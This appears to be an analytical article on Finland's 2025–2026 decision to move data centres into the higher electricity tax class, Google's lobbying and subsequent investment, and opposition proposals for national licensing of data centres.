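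A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year uses 876,000 MWh. It would pay about €1.2 million a year in class II and €20.4 million in class I, a difference of €19.2 million. Opponents of the change often called it a 44-fold increase. That is roughly right for the tax alone, which rose from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kWh. The tax and stockpile fee together rise about 17-fold, because the fee is the same in both classes.

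If Google's new data centres draw an average of 600 MW, the central estimate used earlier, the higher tax rate will cost the company about €115 million a year. The tax adds roughly a third to the €60–75 per megawatt-hour that Google may be paying Fortum, but it is only about a tenth of the servers' depreciation per megawatt-hour. It therefore matters less to a company running expensive AI chips than to one that rents out space or mines cryptocurrency.

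### How the reduced rate ended

Data centres above 5 MW joined class II, the lower electricity tax rate, in 2014. In 2022 Finland lowered the threshold to 0.5 MW and set conditions on waste heat and energy efficiency for newcomers. In 2024, 15 data centres bought about 1.3 TWh at the lower rate and saved about €30 million, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi sähkön ja eräiden polttoaineiden valmisteverosta* (2025), the bill that ended the lower rate for data centres. Google probably received around half of that saving, since its Hamina data centre uses about 0.7 TWh a year.

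In spring 2025 the government decided not to raise value-added tax on sweets and chocolate, and it needed other revenue to fill the gap, as the Finance Ministry's Parkkonen and Kiviluoto (2025) explained in *Konesalien sähköverotuen poistaminen HE 156/2025*. It chose to move mines and data centres into electricity tax class I. The consultation drew 125 responses, almost all asking the government to withdraw the plan. The coalition confirmed the data centre part on 10 October and sent the bill to Parliament on 23 October.

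The ministry expected the change to raise €47 million a year at 2026 levels of consumption and €74 million by 2029. Another reason for the change was the potential cost of keeping the low rate, which the Finnish Government calculated at a further €380 million a year if companies built another 3,000 MW of data centres.

On the day it submitted the bill, the government promised data centres a new form of support. By 5 December its economic policy ministers had agreed on the outline of a ten-year tax refund, which would be linked to electricity use and cost the state no more than €30 million a year. The Finnish Parliament's Finance Committee backed both the tax rise and the refund in *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp* (2025). The committee's Social Democrats wanted to keep the low rate and attach binding conditions on demand response, waste heat and research staff. Its Left Alliance member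 wanted the low rate to end six months sooner, with no replacement. The bill had its second reading on 15 December, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 129/2025 rd* (2025).

After talks on the 2027 budget, Finance Minister Riikka Purra announced the cancellation of the refund, which never started, saying that Finland's appeal to data centre investors did not depend on tax subsidies. Orpo said the country remained very attractive but also had to consider whether it had enough electricity, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026).

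Even if Google had received the entire €30 million refund, the money would have covered only about a quarter of the extra tax on its new data centres. The extra tax resulted from losing the low rate, which Google had known about since December 2025.

### Google's warnings and lobbying

Google had warned that Finland could lose investment because of the tax. In April 2025 Teknologiateollisuus (2025) quoted Antti Järvinen, Google's head in Finland, as saying that the company had to reassess how much it dared to invest there, and when, because nobody wanted to operate in such an unpredictable environment. The obvious projects to reconsider were those in Kajaani and Muhos, where Google had already bought land.

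The same month, objectors in Hamina, where Google already had a data centre, made a fuller case in a consultation response, *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle laiksi sähkön ja eräiden polttoaineiden valmisteverosta* (2025). The government had attributed investors' interest mainly to cheap, clean electricity, a stable grid, clean water and a cool climate. The objectors asked which of these the other Nordic countries could not offer, and argued that the low tax class was the main reason companies had looked at Finland. They suggested tax incentives for data centres that reuse heat and take part in demand response.

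The Municipality of Muhos also objected. It calculated that the annual tax on a hypothetical 1,000 MW site would rise from about €5 million to about €200 million, and asked whether that was still reasonable.

Kavanagh (2025) reported in *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax* in November 2025 that Google had put its plans on hold. But it kept preparing the sites. Tuike published its environmental assessment programmes for Kajaani and Muhos in June and September 2025, after the government announced the tax rise. By April 2026 it was seeking permits for Muhos without waiting for an assessment.

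The newspaper Ilta-Sanomat later used a freedom of information request to obtain emails about Google's contacts with ministers. Littow Putkonen (2026, *IS*) summarised its findings for Kaleva. Google's representatives sought meetings with Purra in 2025 and 2026, and one took place in March. Purra told Ilta-Sanomat that she had tried to avoid being lobbied directly, though electricity tax came up. Orpo also met Google about data centres. The company told several members of the government that losing the tax relief could put investments at risk.

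Google made much the same argument in private as in public, and Littow Putkonen reported nothing improper. The industry's campaign had some success for a while, since the government planned a refund after hearing the objections. Google was one of many objectors, so its influence on that plan is impossible to determine.

In the emails, Google warned ministers that investment was in danger, but it then announced its largest investment in Europe without the relief it had asked for. Ministers therefore have good reason to be sceptical if Google makes similar warnings about grid rules or licensing.

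### What Google's decision shows about the tax

Google's announcement is good evidence for Purra's view because the company had more to lose from the tax than almost any other investor. However, the eight-day gap makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A 22-year nuclear contract takes months to negotiate, so Google must have made most of its decisions while the government was still planning the refund. Google could have delayed the announcement after 1 September, but the refund was too small to justify abandoning the plan.

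The government probably also knew about Google's investment before it was announced. Orpo and Multala both supplied quotations for Google's press release, and companies normally collect these in advance. If ministers knew by 1 September that Google was about to commit, they could cancel the refund with little risk of losing the investment.

Tax rates in neighbouring countries also help explain why Google stayed. The table uses the rates in the Finnish Government's bill and excludes Finland's stockpile fee.

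| Country and period | Tax on data centres, cents per kWh | Annual cost for a steady 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, until June 2026 | 0.05 | €0.4 million |
| Norway, 2025 | About 1.3 | €11 million |
| Finland, from July 2026 | 2.24 | €20 million |
| Parts of northern Sweden, 2025 | About 3.1 | €27 million |
| Rest of Sweden, 2025 | About 4.0 | €35 million |

Sweden and Norway ended their tax relief for data centres in 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Finland government tax proposal worries datacentre investors*, the Swedish change shifted new construction to Finland in 2024 and 2025. Tax differences can therefore influence where companies build, although the AI boom was also increasing demand. Finland has lost most of its advantage, but its rate is still below Sweden's 2025 rates. Sweden planned to cut its general rate by about 0.7 cents in 2026, which would make tax rates in the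 north of the two countries nearly equal.

The AI boom may also have made Google more willing to accept the tax, since a company short of computing capacity may invest despite a tax that would otherwise deter it. Google's decision is therefore weak evidence of how investors will respond if demand for AI slows.

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, put a €1 billion Finnish data centre under review in 2025 because of the electricity tax. Jouni Salonen of Business Finland told Computer Weekly that companies could hardly make investment decisions while the tax was unclear. Energiateollisuus (2025), the energy industry's association, said in October that the threat of a tax increase had already halted data centre investments and projects to use the centres' heat.

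Veli-Matti Mattila, whom the government had appointed to study the industry, concluded that Finland would not compete successfully for good data centres if they had to pay the higher electricity tax rate, according to Ground News' *Wind Power in Eastern Finland and Electricity Tax Relief for Data Centers*. The Finance Ministry, however, thought that some projects might go elsewhere but that the overall effect could be small because Finland's other attractions would remain.

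So far the ministry looks closer to the truth, at least for the largest companies. Microsoft signed its preliminary land agreement on the west coast in June 2026, knowing that the low rate was about to end. But the refund was still planned then, and a preliminary agreement commits a company to little. Smaller operators that rent out server space may find it harder to absorb the tax, and Google's decision is weak evidence of what they will do.

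It is also unclear whether Google would have built more at the lower rate. Its current project at Muhos has two server buildings, compared with nine in the assessment programme, but the company has not linked the difference to tax.

The repeated changes of policy may do more harm than the rate itself. In about a year and a half, the government decided to end the relief, promised a replacement, agreed its outline and then dropped it. A company planning a 20-year investment has to allow for Finland changing the rules again, which is what Järvinen complained about.

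The higher rate makes Google's programme much more valuable to the state. At an average draw of 600 MW, the new data centres would pay about €118 million a year in electricity tax, compared with the roughly €75 million that Google's other taxes might add. The state would lose part of this through lower corporate tax, because a higher electricity bill reduces taxable profit. The electricity tax is still about as large as what Finnish electricity buyers may pay extra because of Google's demand. But the money goes to the state budget, so households will benefit only if politicians pass it on.

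### The opposition's call for national licensing

The day after Google's announcement, opposition politicians called for the state to take more control of new data centres. Centre Party leader Antti Kaikkonen told Lehto that Finland needed a national permitting system because "no one is really looking after the overall picture". The Left Alliance's parliamentary group demanded national guidance and an approval procedure for new projects, according to Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliitosta varoitus* (2026). The group's deputy chair, Timo Furuholm, said Finland would run short of electricity and grid capacity without regulation, and accused Orpo of trusting the technology companies' assurances too readily.

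The Social Democrats, who were leading the polls, were more cautious. Their MP Niina Malm welcomed the investments and said Finland should treat the availability of affordable electricity as a matter of internal security. She did not call for licensing in the remarks Lehto quoted.

On 18 September another Social Democrat, Ville Skinnari, proposed a more specific bill. It would require an environmental impact assessment, which is not a licence, for every data centre of 50 MW or more, according to Demokraatti's *Ville Skinnarilta aloite* (2026). The present threshold for backup generators corresponds to about 120 MW, so the bill would cover many more medium-sized projects. It would change little for Google, whose northern sites already need assessments.

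The best argument for national licensing is that municipalities receive the property tax from a data centre while electricity users all over the country share the effect on prices. A council can reasonably approve a project that is good for its own residents but bad for Finland as a whole. Fingrid cannot correct for this because it has no legal power to rank industrial projects.

A licence would need clear criteria, however, and neither Kaikkonen nor the Left Alliance gave any in these statements. Officials could judge projects by jobs, location, flexibility or new electricity generation, and each criterion would favour different companies. Requiring data centres to cut demand on cold, windless days would address electricity shortages more directly than a general licence.

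### Proposals for data centres to bring their own power

None of these September proposals would have required data centres to provide their own electricity. The Centre Party came closer to such a requirement in October, when it proposed restraining electricity prices, especially when consumption is high, through new charges and obligations for data centres. It also wanted to abolish electricity tax for households, as Laukka (2026) reported in *Keskusta esittää sähköveron poistoa kotitalouksilta*.

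The tax cut would more than compensate most households for the effect of data centres on prices. A household using 5 MWh a year pays about €112 in electricity tax, before value-added tax, while Google's new demand may add about €6 to its bill. Class I electricity tax brought in €892 million in 2024. If households pay half of that, the state would lose about €450 million a year, as much as it would collect from data centres using 20 TWh. To cover this, the Centre Party would need either very rapid growth in data centres or high new charges, since VTT's highest forecast for their electricity use in 2030 is 23 TWh.

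The government's planned grid law would reportedly give large data centres better access to the grid if they generate electricity locally, which is a form of own-power rule. The effect of such a rule would depend on what counts as a company's own power. If existing plants elsewhere in Finland counted, Google could cite Loviisa and would have to change very little. But if only new plants that can run in calm winter weather counted, its present contracts would cover almost none of its demand.

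### The government's answer

The government did not immediately respond when Lehto asked about the opposition's demands. Orpo had already said that the deal would help the economy and that electricity prices would stay under control.

Finland has no special permit for data centres, although developers need the usual building and environmental permits. Before Google's announcement, the government was already planning to require a special permit for some projects. In July it published a draft law that would make permits compulsory for foreign investors' data centres, according to *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (Uusitalo, 2026). Business groups feared that the law would drive investors away. It would cover American companies such as Google, but a rule aimed at foreign investors is a poor way to manage electricity demand, because a Finnish-owned data centre uses just as much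 power.

The government's main response to the pressure on electricity is therefore its law on grid priority, which was behind schedule in November and which the next government may have to finish after the April 2027 election. The Left has kept pressing for a wider plan, according to Jacobin's *In Finland, the Left Can Lead on Fair AI Policy* (2026), and a change of government would make some form of licensing more likely.

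For *Kuusi kysymystä datakeskuksista, joihin kansanedustajaehdokas voi joutua vastaamaan*, Saksi (2026) interviewed 40 municipal leaders in autumn 2026. About a quarter wanted national steering, while some warned that sudden regulation could damage the trust of companies and municipalities. More than half said that whether a project goes ahead depends on the grid. About a quarter described pressure directed at individuals, and Saksi found that municipal leaders are criticised for decisions that others make. On 4 December, Saksi still presented the state's role as an open question for election candidates.

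A licensing law passed by the next Parliament would probably come too late to stop Google's first northern buildings if they receive their permits in 2027. It could affect the later ones, which make up most of the 21 buildings in the assessment programmes.

### Denmark's pause on grid connections

Denmark has paused new grid connections outright because its grid could not absorb the demand, according to The Next Web. In Finland, Fingrid restricted new industrial connections until 2027 in the south, but not in the north, where Google is building.

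A pause takes effect much faster than a licensing law, but it can hold up factories and other projects that a country wants. Licensing would let the Finnish government choose between projects, though each one would face more delay and political argument.

The Next Web concluded that data centres must now bring new power generation to set up in the Nordic countries. Finland has no such general requirement. A power contract like the one for Loviisa would not solve Denmark's problem of a full grid, because it adds no grid capacity.
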